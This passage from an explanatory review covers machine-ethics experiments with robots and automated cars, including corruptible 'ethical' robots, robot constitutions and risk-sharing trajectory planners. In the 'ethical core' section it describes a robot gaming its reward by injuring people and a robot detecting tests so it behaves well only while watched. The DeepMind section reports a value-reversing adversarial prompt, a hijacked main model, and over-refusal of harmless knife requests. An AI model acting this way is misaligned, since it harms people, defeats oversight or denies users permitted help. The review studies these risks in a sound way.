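The score is 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at half a metre. If the human's score is 0.75 or lower, meaning the human is within about 36 centimetres of the danger, the program considers only the human's safety. If it is higher, the program also considers the robot's own safety and whether the robot obeys its orders. Obedience scores 1 and disobedience −1, a difference that always outweighs the robot's own safety.

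These numbers produced the same ranking of priorities as Asimov's laws. Without an order, the blue robot stayed away from the dangerous table, but it went there when the red robot told it to. When the red robot walked towards the danger, the blue robot stepped into its path, even though this put the blue robot closer to the danger than the red one. In the last experiment, the blue robot had an order to go to the safe table while the red robot was walking into danger. It stopped the red robot first and then carried out the order.

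In the blue robot's model, humans walk in straight lines and stop when a robot comes within half a metre. The experimenters had programmed the red robot to do the same. The trials therefore show that the prediction and scoring work on real motors in real time, but they cannot show that the model is right about people, because a real person might walk around the robot instead of stopping.

To prevent needless switching, Vanderelst and Winfield also had the ethical program override the robot's current plan only if the best option beat the next best by at least 0.2. This would stop a robot from abandoning one rescue for another of nearly equal value. However, if two people were in equal danger from the start, neither rescue would beat the other by 0.2, and a robot that followed the rule literally would carry on with its errand. Vanderelst and Winfield tested the rule with only one human.

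### Changing one line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018), the same pair showed that such a robot is easy to corrupt. The NAO robots played a version of the shell game, in which a swindler hides a ball under one of several cups. Two buttons, one right and one wrong, replaced the cups. The blue robot knew which button was right, and the red robot, which stood in for a human, had to guess. The blue robot could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and its program assumed that the human would follow its advice.

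The program predicted how far the human and the robot would each end up from the wrong button. It used the same curve as before to turn these distances into two scores, q_h for the human and q_e for the robot. One line of code determined which score the robot maximised.

| Robot | It maximises | If the human heads for the right button | If the human heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | q_h | It does nothing | It points to the right button, and the human switches |
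| Competitive | q_e | It takes the right button and blocks the human | It takes the right button and lets the human lose |
| Aggressive | −q_h | It points to the wrong button, and the human switches | It does nothing |

The first two robots correspond to the altruist and the egoist in Sugarscape, which have selfishness factors of 0 and 1. An attacker could therefore change the same number that researchers vary to compare ethical theories. A similar change could happen by accident, and Nallur warns that a typing error that leaves the code valid could reverse the Asimov robot's priorities.

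Vanderelst and Winfield discuss three dangers of ethical robots. A manufacturer could hide behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen hid software that cheated emissions tests. A user or technician could choose harmful settings, so they advise against adjustable ethics. Most seriously, someone could hack the ethical rules of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Encryption would help, and so would making a robot switch off its ethical rules when a secure server cannot confirm them, but they doubt either would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that the risks raise "serious doubts" about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots.

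That conclusion goes further than the experiment. The team changed its own code, which is little evidence of how easily an outsider could do so. Also, the dangerous ability is predicting what people will do, and a car needs that to avoid pedestrians whether or not it has explicit ethics. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a robot without explicit ethics is harder to turn into a weapon because its behaviour does not depend on a few rules. This may be true, but they did not test it. They also tested only one robot with one human at a time and never simulated a society of competitive or aggressive robots, which would have shown the effects on a fleet.

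### Testing a copy while the robot works

The Bristol robot never checks the rule it uses to score its actions. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz propose a way to keep checking how a robot makes decisions. They are responding to plans for an emergency stop button that an AI system cannot learn to resist, and they argue that the system may already have done harm by the time someone presses it.

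Their alternative is an "ethical core", which runs underneath the robot's control program, where that program cannot detect or alter it. At irregular intervals, the core copies the running program and connects the copy to a simulation that matches what the robot is sensing at that moment. It then develops the simulated scene into a moral problem with a known right answer, while the real robot keeps working. If the copy handles the problem properly, the core discards the copy. If not, the core brings the real robot to a safe stop.

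Arnold and Scheutz give the example of a rescue robot that learns on the job and scores points for each wounded person it reports. It discovers that injuring healthy people gives it more to report. A simulated encounter with a healthy person could expose this before the robot hurts anyone.

The scenes would have to be very realistic. The Bristol team could tolerate errors in its simulator because the cameras corrected them every half second, and the errors shrank as the robot approached the human. A test scene gets no such correction, since the events in it never happen. If flaws in the scenes made a well-behaved robot fail one test in 1,000, hourly testing would shut it down by mistake about once every six weeks.

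A robot might also learn to recognise the tests. Arnold and Scheutz argue that a robot could not easily fake a pass, because a computer can easily generate a moral problem together with its solution but has difficulty solving one. This argument does not cover a robot that already knows the right answer, which only has to notice that the scene is artificial and behave well until it ends. Arnold and Scheutz accept that passing does not prove that a robot is ethical, and they would rather verify a system built on explicit principles. They intend the core for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect.

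They present the core as a preliminary model and do not report building it or simulating a society of robots that use it. They also leave open how to judge a robot that works with others and might do wrong itself, help another machine do wrong, or fail to stop it. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study, each programmer agent might have passed a test of its own module even though the team's program left patients untreated.

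### A medication robot with an adjustable character

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulate a variation on the Andersons' dilemma in which a robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, which protects the resident's health but overrides the resident's choice. It can also remind the resident again or only record the missed dose.

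The robot starts from two fixed rules: obey the resident, and report any dose that the resident acknowledged but did not take. It also scores each action for well-being and autonomy. For autonomy, obeying an instruction scores 1, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and alerting the care worker scores −0.7. Each further reminder subtracts another 0.1. The well-being scores depend on the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. Finally, the robot looks up the three most similar cases in a collection judged by a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care.

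The robot's "character", which draws on virtue ethics, is a set of numbers for how much it values autonomy, how much it values well-being and how much risk it accepts. The robot may break a rule only if the practitioner's judgements support doing so and the result fits its character. Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six cases, with medicines ranging from a painkiller (low importance) to insulin (high importance).

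| Importance of medicine | Doses already missed | Values autonomy, avoids risk | Values autonomy, accepts risk | Moderate | Values well-being, accepts risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then records | Reminds, then alerts |
| Medium | 0 | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Reminds, then alerts | Alerts at once |
| High | 0 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
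| Low | 2 | Keeps reminding | Reminds, then records | Keeps reminding | Alerts at once |
| Medium | 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |
| High | 2 | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once | Alerts at once |

In three of the six cases, the robot's character made no difference because the practitioner agreed with the rule that the robot should report the missed dose. In the other three, a robot that avoided risk could end up nagging, because recording the missed dose was too risky for it and alerting the care worker intruded too much on the resident's autonomy.

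Two ethicists rated each robot's behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The averages for the four characters ranged from 3.9 to 4.3, and only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to take the robot's character into account. When the resident had missed two doses of a medicine of medium importance, all four robots did the same thing, yet one ethicist gave them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The 3s went to the two robots that most valued autonomy, because the ethicist expected them to defer more to the resident. These ratings partly measure whether a robot acts in character, so they are weak evidence that it acts well.

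Ramanayake and Nallur want care homes to adjust a robot's character to local expectations. Vanderelst and Winfield advised against this kind of setting. The fixed rules and the practitioner's cases limit the damage a bad setting can do, as the identical alerts for insulin show. But a care home can also edit the cases, so the protection depends on who is allowed to change them.

The study used software for agent-based models, but its world contained just one robot and one resident, who never took the medicine. A larger simulation could have shown what happens when robots with different characters work in the same home, for example when one alerts the staff about a refusal that another only records. No real residents took part, and Ramanayake and Nallur say that the simplified version is not for real-world use. According to Nallur, nobody tested the Andersons' earlier program, MedEthEx, with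 people in its intended setting either.

### Constitutions for robots

Robots controlled by language models can take their rules in plain English. In January 2024, Google DeepMind announced AutoRT, a system that uses robots to gather training data. People wrote its "robot constitution" by hand, taking inspiration from Asimov's laws. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) object in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a list of rules written by hand cannot cover the huge variety of rare hazards in homes and workplaces.

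Their own method, also from Google DeepMind, generates the rules from examples. It starts with a photograph of an ordinary scene. A model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The model then writes safe and unsafe instructions for a robot in that scene, along with a rule against the unsafe ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. To refine a rule, the model generates a case where the rule would give the wrong result, then adds an amendment. For example, Asimov's first law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

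The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, a large set of test questions that also draws on injury reports from American hospitals. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model has to judge whether the instruction is undesirable or breaks its constitution. The score is how often its answers match people's. In a second, "adversary" test, the model was told to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now old.

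| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal test | Adversary test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

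The 84.3% that Sermanet and colleagues highlight is an average of the two tests. In the normal test, the best generated constitution scored only about four points higher than no constitution, and the much shorter "Good Person" text scored slightly higher still. The long constitution did better only when the prompt had reversed the model's values. Even then, as Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison with no constitution is uneven, because a model without one had to answer a vaguer question. Amendments did not always help, and they made Asimov's laws worse.

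Asking a model to do what a good person would do, which is close to virtue ethics, works well if the model already has good judgement. If it does not, detailed rules work better, because models with good and poor judgement will interpret "Do not exit the fenced area" the same way. A designer who is unsure of the model's judgement therefore has a reason to prefer duty-based rules, though a rule text of nearly 300,000 characters is too long for most people to check and slows the robot down.

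Sermanet and colleagues also tested a second model as a safety checker in a robot after an attacker had taken over its main model. With some constitutions, the checker caught all of the attacker's commands, but it also did so without a constitution when it had to reason step by step and was reminded that everything was real. The test had only seven driving situations, and the command was dangerous in every one, so a checker that made the robot useless by refusing everything would also have scored 100%.

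In a live demonstration, the model sometimes refused too much. Users held a camera over a table and asked whether they could use a knife on the object there. The model correctly allowed them to cut a banana but not a hand. On another occasion, it refused to let them cut the banana because it was "fragile", and it refused the egg because it treated it as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues attribute the banana refusal to a lack of common sense and consider the egg refusal a moral judgement on which people disagree.

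Google DeepMind has since trained its robot reasoning model on ASIMOV questions, according to *Gemini Robotics* (2025). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark, with videos, better coverage of rare injuries and questions about physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, gives examples of the common sense this benchmark tests, such as knowing that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a child should not be given a hot cup of coffee.

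The 2026 version, ASIMOV-Agentic, moves from judging instructions towards running a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether the reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is unsure. Parada also reports that the new reasoning model is better at detecting people nearby and can stop the robot safely if someone comes too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that stopping for people is still a research feature, not a guaranteed safety system.

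Sermanet and colleagues did not simulate a society of robots before writing their constitutions, and the later benchmarks, as Google DeepMind describes them, test one decision-maker at a time. But Parada also announced that different types of robot can now work together on tasks that one could not do alone. A robot that reliably refuses unsafe actions may still act as if another member of its team has checked the stove.

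## Ethical rules for automated cars, from simulation to the road

An automated car's software compares many possible paths several times a second and picks the one with the best score. Whoever writes the scoring formula decides how the car weighs its passengers' time and safety against everyone else's, whether or not they think of this as ethics. Several research groups have deliberately written ethical theories into the formula and tested the results, mostly in simulation and occasionally on a closed course.

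### Costs, duties and the vehicle's role

Gerdes and Thornton, two engineers at Stanford University, treat driving as a control problem, in which a program chooses the steering, brake, throttle and gear settings that best achieve a set of goals. A goal can be a *cost*, which is something to keep low, such as distance from the intended path, or a *constraint*, which is a limit the program may not cross for any benefit. The program can accept more of one cost to reduce another. In *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* (2016), Sarah Thornton and colleagues matched costs with consequentialism and constraints with deontology, and applied the scheme to a steering controller.

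In an invented case, a broken-down van blocks the lane, and a car can pass it only by crossing a solid centre line. If the car treats the line as a constraint, it waits until someone tows the van away. If crossing the line only adds a penalty, the car's choice depends on how heavily that penalty is weighted. If the penalty for waiting is 20 points and passing the van takes the car one metre over the line, the car waits at a weight of 50 points per metre and goes round at 5. Thornton and colleagues let the vehicle's role guide such weights, an idea they took from virtue ethics. An ambulance with a patient on board, for example, has a better reason to cross the line than a family car.

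The three theories are hard to keep separate in practice. Sometimes no possible action satisfies all of a program's strict constraints, so engineers often replace a constraint with a very large penalty for violating it. A duty then differs from a preference only in the size of its penalty. The role-based weights also go into a sum of penalties, so the "virtuous" ambulance decides as a consequentialist with unusual priorities would.

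*Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018), part of the Stanford work, describes a program that controls a car's speed near a pedestrian who may step into the road. The program cannot observe the pedestrian's intention, so it chooses the car's acceleration based on the probability that the person will cross. Thornton ran it in real time on an experimental car on a closed course. Such a trial can show that a car can carry out the policy, but not how pedestrians would behave once they had learned what to expect.

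### Sharing risk among road users

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) starts from ordinary driving, whereas public debate about automated cars has centred on dilemmas in which the car must choose whom to kill. A car that passes between a truck and a cyclist puts the cyclist at more risk if it keeps right and its own passengers at more risk if it keeps left. Any position it takes distributes risk between them, even when nobody crashes.

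Their planner, developed at the Technical University of Munich, generates many candidate trajectories and estimates each road user's risk on each of them. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where the others will go. The harm comes from American accident records and depends mainly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

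Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × closing speed,

where *m* is mass. If a car of 1,500 kilograms hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a closing speed of 30 kilometres per hour, the cyclist's speed changes by about 28 and the car's by less than 2. The model also assigns more harm to people without a vehicle around them. It leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics.

The planner then adds up costs for four principles:

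| Principle | What it asks the planner to do |
|---|---|
| Bayes (utilitarian) | Keep the average risk of all road users low |
| Equality | Keep the differences between their risks small |
| Maximin | Keep the greatest possible harm to anyone low, however unlikely it is |
| Responsibility | Give less weight to the risk of those who created the danger |

A fifth principle constrains the planner, which may not choose a trajectory above a maximum acceptable risk if one within that limit exists. If none exists, the planner ignores speed and comfort and considers only risk, so the car always has a trajectory it is allowed to take.

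Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, gives a case with two people and two possible trajectories in which the principles lead to different choices. Trajectory A has a 50% chance of doing the greatest possible harm (1.0) to one person and puts the other in no danger. Trajectory B has a 50% chance of doing harm of 0.6 to each.

| | Trajectory A | Trajectory B |
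|---|---|---|
| Risk to person 1 | 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Risk to person 2 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Average risk (Bayes) | **0.25** | 0.30 |
| Difference in risk (equality) | 0.5 | **0** |
| Greatest harm (maximin) | 1.0 | **0.6** |

The utilitarian principle favours A, because the total risk is lower. The equality and maximin principles favour B, because it spares person 1 the worst outcome. With the weights that Geisslinger later used (0.53 for the utilitarian principle, called Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin), the weighted total is 0.54 for A and 0.37 for B, so the planner chooses B, which has the lower total. It would choose A only if the utilitarian principle had roughly nine tenths of the total weight or more.

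Each principle also gives bad results when used alone. Geisslinger shows that equality alone would choose certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them, because the first option treats both alike. Maximin disregards probability, so it would accept a certain harm of 0.9 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 1.0. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) reports critics' objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that they can directly oppose each other. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) were among the planner's critics, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. But the planner combines the principles because they can oppose each other, and who should set the weights is a harder question.

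Geisslinger set the weights by surveying the public online and averaging 247 people's answers to nine questions like the one above. Most respondents were German, about 80% were men, and the typical age was between 20 and 30. Geisslinger acknowledges this bias and a more basic problem: an average of conflicting views is a compromise that nobody may accept.

The responsibility principle is meant to discourage people from, say, running in front of an automated car because they know it will stop. The formula printed in 2022 has a flaw. The Bayes term divides everyone's risk by the number of road users, *n*, but the responsibility term subtracts a share *r* of the responsible person's risk without dividing it by *n*. Together, the two terms give that person's risk a weight of 1/*n* − *r*. With five road users and a responsibility of 0.3, the weight is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so these terms would reward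 putting the careless pedestrian in more danger. Geisslinger and colleagues say the planner never does this without a benefit to others. Perhaps their program scales the term differently, but anyone who works from the paper should check.

### Two thousand scenarios

Geisslinger compared six versions of the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. The "ethical" version uses the survey weights, the selfish one minimises only the car's own risk, and the baseline does not consider risk. A harm of 1 corresponds to one certain serious injury. The figures for people in other vehicles are Geisslinger's total for third parties minus the figures for pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people.

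| Planner | Automated car | Other vehicles | Unprotected people | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

Any reasonable attention to risk, even if selfish, nearly halved the harm. The ethical planner cut harm to unprotected people by more than half compared with the selfish one. Harm to the automated car rose by 0.51 and harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, so people in other vehicles bore about two thirds of the increase. The table therefore only partly supports Geisslinger's description of the result as a shift of harm from unprotected people to the automated car.

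The maximin planner, which applies Rawls's priority for the worst-off, left unprotected people with more harm than the selfish planner did. This is probably because it ignores probability, so in avoiding the worst possible collision it may choose a path where several others are likely. As with the copying rule in the message network, the fault seems to lie in the encoding. A version that minimised the greatest *risk* to anyone would take probability into account and would also choose trajectory B in the worked example.

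The plain utilitarian planner performed almost the same as the ethical one. It did slightly better in total, which is the measure it optimizes, and slightly worse for unprotected people. These results give little support to the idea that mixing principles makes a large difference. The totals also come from a small number of accidents, and Geisslinger gives no margins of error for them, so a gap of 0.08 between two planners is not meaningful.

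The limit on acceptable risk had a larger effect than the choice between the ethical and selfish formulas. In the 2,000 scenarios, a limit of 10⁻⁵ reduced the ethical planner's total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but tightening it to 10⁻⁶ raised the harm to 12.73. Geisslinger suspects the simulated traffic caused this increase, because the other road users follow fixed tracks, so the vehicle behind drives into the car if it stops. In a separate example, a much stricter limit kept the car behind a slow scooter on a road with heavy oncoming traffic, where the same planner without a limit would have overtaken.

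That limitation affects the whole experiment and made the responsibility principle impossible to test, since only the automated car could ever prevent a collision. In *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), a driving program learns from a penalty that combines the probability and harm of collisions, with extra practice on rare, dangerous moments. It does better than its baselines on recorded traffic with cyclists and pedestrians, but the same kind of limitation applies wherever the traffic is a recording.

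In February 2023, the Technical University of Munich announced that it would test the planner on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen van (TUM, 2023). Geisslinger's thesis, accepted in April 2024, still lists road tests as future work. Speed was one obstacle, because the car needs a new plan every tenth of a second. On a single laptop core, the prototype took about 107 milliseconds just to predict the movements of five road users, plus 2.7 milliseconds for each trajectory it considered. The ethical formula took almost none of that time. Nearly all the extra work went into estimating the risks, and faster code running in parallel could probably solve the problem.

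All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) reports that EDGAR has since completed a drive in Berlin under "Level 4" conditions, meaning that the car drives itself within a defined area. The drive was meant to try out a new test method from TÜV, the German inspection organisation. It did not compare ethical rules, and a successful drive would be little evidence of how the car divides risk in an emergency.

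### Whose risk, and who estimates it?

Tolksdorf and colleagues, at universities in the Netherlands and Germany, object that Geisslinger's planner assesses all risk from the automated car's position. When the car overtakes and cuts in, it may be following an exact plan, but the driver it has just passed, who could not see it in the blind spot, has good reason to be alarmed. They also object that the planner doesn't account for how much worse a collision can be for one party than for the other. The first objection is valid, but the second is mistaken because the harm formula includes both mass and protection.

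Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the automated car's next move and counts that uncertainty as part of the road user's risk. It can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). These settings are nearly the same as selfishness factors of 1, 0 and 0.5 in Sugarscape. They ran 683 scenarios, four fifths of them at T-junctions.

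Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one accepted 7.5–8.7% more risk for the car and reduced the risk to each of the others by 8.4–22.3%. The collective planner had the lowest total risk of the three, as expected, since it minimises that total. The altruistic planner had the highest, because it endangered the car considerably and protected the others little more than the collective planner did. Pure altruism also failed in the Sugarscape simulations, but for a different reason. It failed here because a collision usually hurts both sides, and a planner that considers the risk to only one side leaves out relevant information.

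Considering other people's uncertainty did not always make the car more cautious. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the others could predict its path well, and slowed to take a larger gap behind when they could not. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other drivers expect from an automated car are still at an early stage. Their simulated drivers also don't react to the car by yielding, braking or sounding the horn.

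### Traffic as a society

Traffic becomes a social dilemma once the other drivers react. Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that people have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others, which encourages manufacturers to build them. Everybody may be worse off if the road is full of such cars.

Behrad Toghi and colleagues studied this in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2022), with automated cars that learn by trial and error among simulated human drivers. Each car's reward is

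cos φ × (own reward) + sin φ × (others' reward).

Like Sugarscape's selfishness factor, the angle φ sets how much weight an agent gives its own interests relative to those of others, from 0° for an egoist through 45° for equal weights to 90° for a pure altruist. In the test, a human-driven car had to merge onto a motorway from a slip road. Egoistic cars had no reason to make room, but altruistic ones learned to influence the traffic around them without a programmed rule about yielding, for example by slowing down to open a gap for the merging driver. More merges succeeded, and traffic flow and safety improved.

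This useful emergent behaviour could not have appeared in tests against fixed recordings, because the benefit depends on how the drivers behind respond. But those drivers were computer models. Real drivers might learn that automated cars always give way and start to push in, much as egoists exploited steady cooperators in Tennant and colleagues' games. The transcended traffic lights described earlier were meant to achieve similar coordination through the infrastructure instead of the cars.

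An older experiment, described in *Designing Autonomous Vehicles* (Riaz and Niazi, 2017), simulated a society of trucks, buses, cars and bicycles with social norms. It used NetLogo, a common program for agent-based models. Heavy vehicles have "dominating" personalities, and under the norms the strong should help the weak and the weak should keep their distance. The simulation enforces these norms through a calculated level of fear. For example, a truck that might endanger a small car holds back when a third vehicle appears, because a witness could lead to punishment.

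Riaz and Niazi report that these cars avoided collisions better than cars that moved at random. That is a very low standard, and a fair comparison would have used cars that simply kept a safe distance. The example also suggests, worryingly, that the truck has less reason to follow the norm on an empty road. The model may be realistic, since many human drivers slow down for speed cameras, but it is strange to build bad motives into a machine that could follow the norm without them.

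Riaz and Niazi also describe an experiment by Kumfer and Burgess in which simulated cars followed utilitarianism, respect for persons or virtue ethics in unavoidable crashes. The utilitarian cars caused the fewest deaths and the virtue ethics cars the most. The experiment again judged the theories by a utilitarian measure, the number of deaths, and its virtue ethics program had nothing like the practical judgement that virtue ethicists think virtue requires. Kumfer and Burgess thought virtue ethics might prove the best solution if better AI could support it.

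### How many miles would settle it?

It might seem simpler to put the cars on the road and count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how long that would take. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose an automated fleet drives *n* miles without a death. To be 95% confident that its true rate, *R*, is no higher than the human one, it needs

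n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Robotaxi companies now run much larger fleets, so 275 million miles has become realistic. But a single death raises that requirement to about 435 million miles, and after a major software update the earlier miles may no longer count.

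Ethical rules are harder to test than overall safety, because two cars can be about equally safe and still distribute the danger differently. In Geisslinger's simulation, total harm was only about 2% lower with the ethical planner than with the selfish one. If two fleets' death rates differed by 2%, each fleet would have to cause roughly 19,000 deaths before the difference could be distinguished from chance. At the 2013 death rate, each would have to drive about 1.8 trillion miles, more than half of what Americans drive in a year. If one fleet halved deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, the difference would be detectable after several billion miles. It would be unethical to run either experiment just to find out which theory is better.

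An inspector riding in the car would probably not be able to tell whether it was using an ethical or a selfish planner. Geisslinger found that the two usually chose such similar paths that the difference could hardly be noticed in a single scenario.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Road miles alone cannot show whether an automated vehicle is safe, so regulators combine several kinds of evidence. The United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules requires in its framework document that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Its assessment method starts with a catalogue of traffic scenarios and combines simulation, track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles already in use. The forum set itself a deadline of mid-2026 for a global regulation along these lines.

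Simulation, track tests and road drives compensate for each other's weaknesses. To test how a car responds to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked bus, a simulator can vary the speeds, distances and light thousands of times without endangering anyone. A track test repeats a few of those cases with a real car and a dummy, partly to check whether the simulator was right. A road drive may never include such a pedestrian, but it shows how the car copes with ordinary traffic, including situations nobody thought to put in the catalogue.

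European Union rules from August 2022 allow manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to use simulation results for approval if they can show that the simulator is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability, or what the simulator can represent and what its limits are
- accuracy, or how well its results match measurements
- correctness, or whether the data and code are sound
- usability, including the training of the people who run it
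- fitness for purpose, or whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive

Geisslinger's simulation served its research purpose, but it treats the car as a single point that follows its planned path perfectly, among road users who never respond. A manufacturer can check a simulated braking distance on a track in an afternoon. It is much harder to check whether simulated pedestrians react to an automated car as real ones will after living with such cars for five years, and the case for altruistic driving depends on such reactions.

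### Ethical requirements without an ethical test

Geisslinger's thesis describes the ethical requirements in the EU rules. The system must detect the risk of collision with other road users and take their vulnerability into account. When some risk to human life is unavoidable, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. It also may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside, which appears to rule out the selfish planner.

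Geisslinger concluded in 2024 that existing legislation and recommendations lacked concrete specifications and had no mechanism to verify that a car's decisions comply. An inspector could at least check the ban on using personal characteristics by confirming that the planner has no input for age or sex, although a car whose camera system detects some groups of people less reliably would still pass. Compliance with the rule about people outside the car is harder to check, because a manufacturer could formally comply and still set the weights so that the car nearly always prioritizes its passengers.

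Germany's ethics commission went further than the EU in one respect. It held that software may not set one person's life against another's, but that a general policy of minimising injuries can be acceptable if it reduces every individual's risk to the same extent. Geisslinger considers the planner compliant. Compared with the baseline, it reduced harm to every group, but not to the same extent: by 23% for the automated car, 51% for other vehicles and 81% for unprotected people. Most people would probably consider this inequality fair, but it does not meet the commission's condition as worded.

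Geisslinger suggests a test that needs no access to the code. Regulators could collect scenarios in which different ethical principles lead to clearly different driving and define the acceptable behaviour in each. In some of the 2,000 scenarios, two principles led to paths that were more than ten metres apart after two seconds. Someone would still have to decide which path is right, and a manufacturer that knew the scenarios could tune its cars to pass the test.

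Alternatively, companies could disclose their ethics. Geisslinger proposes that they do this in the same way that Waymo and Cruise, two American robotaxi companies, have published their safety concepts, largely voluntarily. In a safety concept, a company explains how it keeps crashes rare, but it need not say how the car divides the remaining risk between its passengers and a cyclist. A governing theory would determine that division.

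Some companies have come close to stating an ethical rule for their cars. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager told an American car magazine that the company's automated cars would save the people inside first, but the company then denied that this was its policy. In 2017, engineers at Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, published formal rules that define safe distances and rights of way so that a car that obeys them should never cause an accident. These rules are an unusually explicit form of deontology. Geisslinger cites early findings that a car relying only on such rules could put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents, for instance by keeping its right of way when giving it up would have saved someone.

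Disclosure also has a technical limit. A regulator can read the weights in Geisslinger's cost function and argue about whether 0.12 is enough for equality. But many newer systems use neural networks that learned to drive from examples. Their priorities are spread over millions of numbers, and even the company may not know what they are.

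## What the simulations show and what carries over to machines

A regulator deciding how a car should divide risk could look for evidence in simulated societies as well as in trials of robots and cars. The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Theory and encoding | Population | Outcome measure | Main group effect | Physical test reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sugarscape | Utilitarianism, egoism and altruism, as a weight on the agent's own happiness | Uniform; utilitarians with egoists | Survival, population, wealth | Societies do well unless agents ignore themselves or almost ignore others | No |
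| SPECTRA | Four theories, as rules for forwarding messages | Uniform; mixed; some hostile agents | Messages forwarded, burnouts | "Deontic" agents copy hostile neighbours | No |
| BridgeWorld | Virtue ethics, as three traits that experience adjusts | Uniform | Death rate | Mixed motives keep more agents alive than selfishness or love of praise | No |
| Tennant and colleagues' games | Utility, duty and virtue, as rewards | Pairs; mixed groups of 16 | Cooperation, payoffs, equality | Dutiful agents choose partners who exploit them | No |
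| Public civility game | Norms, as penalties and bonuses | Two agents | Injuries, garbage | Large enough rewards make both agents civil | No |
| GovSim | Kant's test, as a sentence in the agent's memory | Five copies of one model | Months survived | The fishery lasts longer | No |
| Altruistic driving | Concern for others, as a weight in the reward | Automated cars among simulated drivers | Successful merges | Cars open gaps for merging drivers | No |
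| Munich planner | Four principles, as weighted costs | One automated car in recorded traffic | Expected harm | None, because the other traffic cannot react | None that compares the principles |
| Bristol robots | Human safety first, as a score for predicted results | One ethical robot, one or two "humans" | Rescues | None, but the robot wavers between two humans | Yes, in a small arena |

The studies with several ethical agents were all simulations, and the physical trials in Bristol and on Stanford's closed course each had only one machine making ethical decisions. None of these studies checked a result from a simulated society against physical machines, so any claim that such results carry over has to rely on argument.

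### Two kinds of duty, two verdicts

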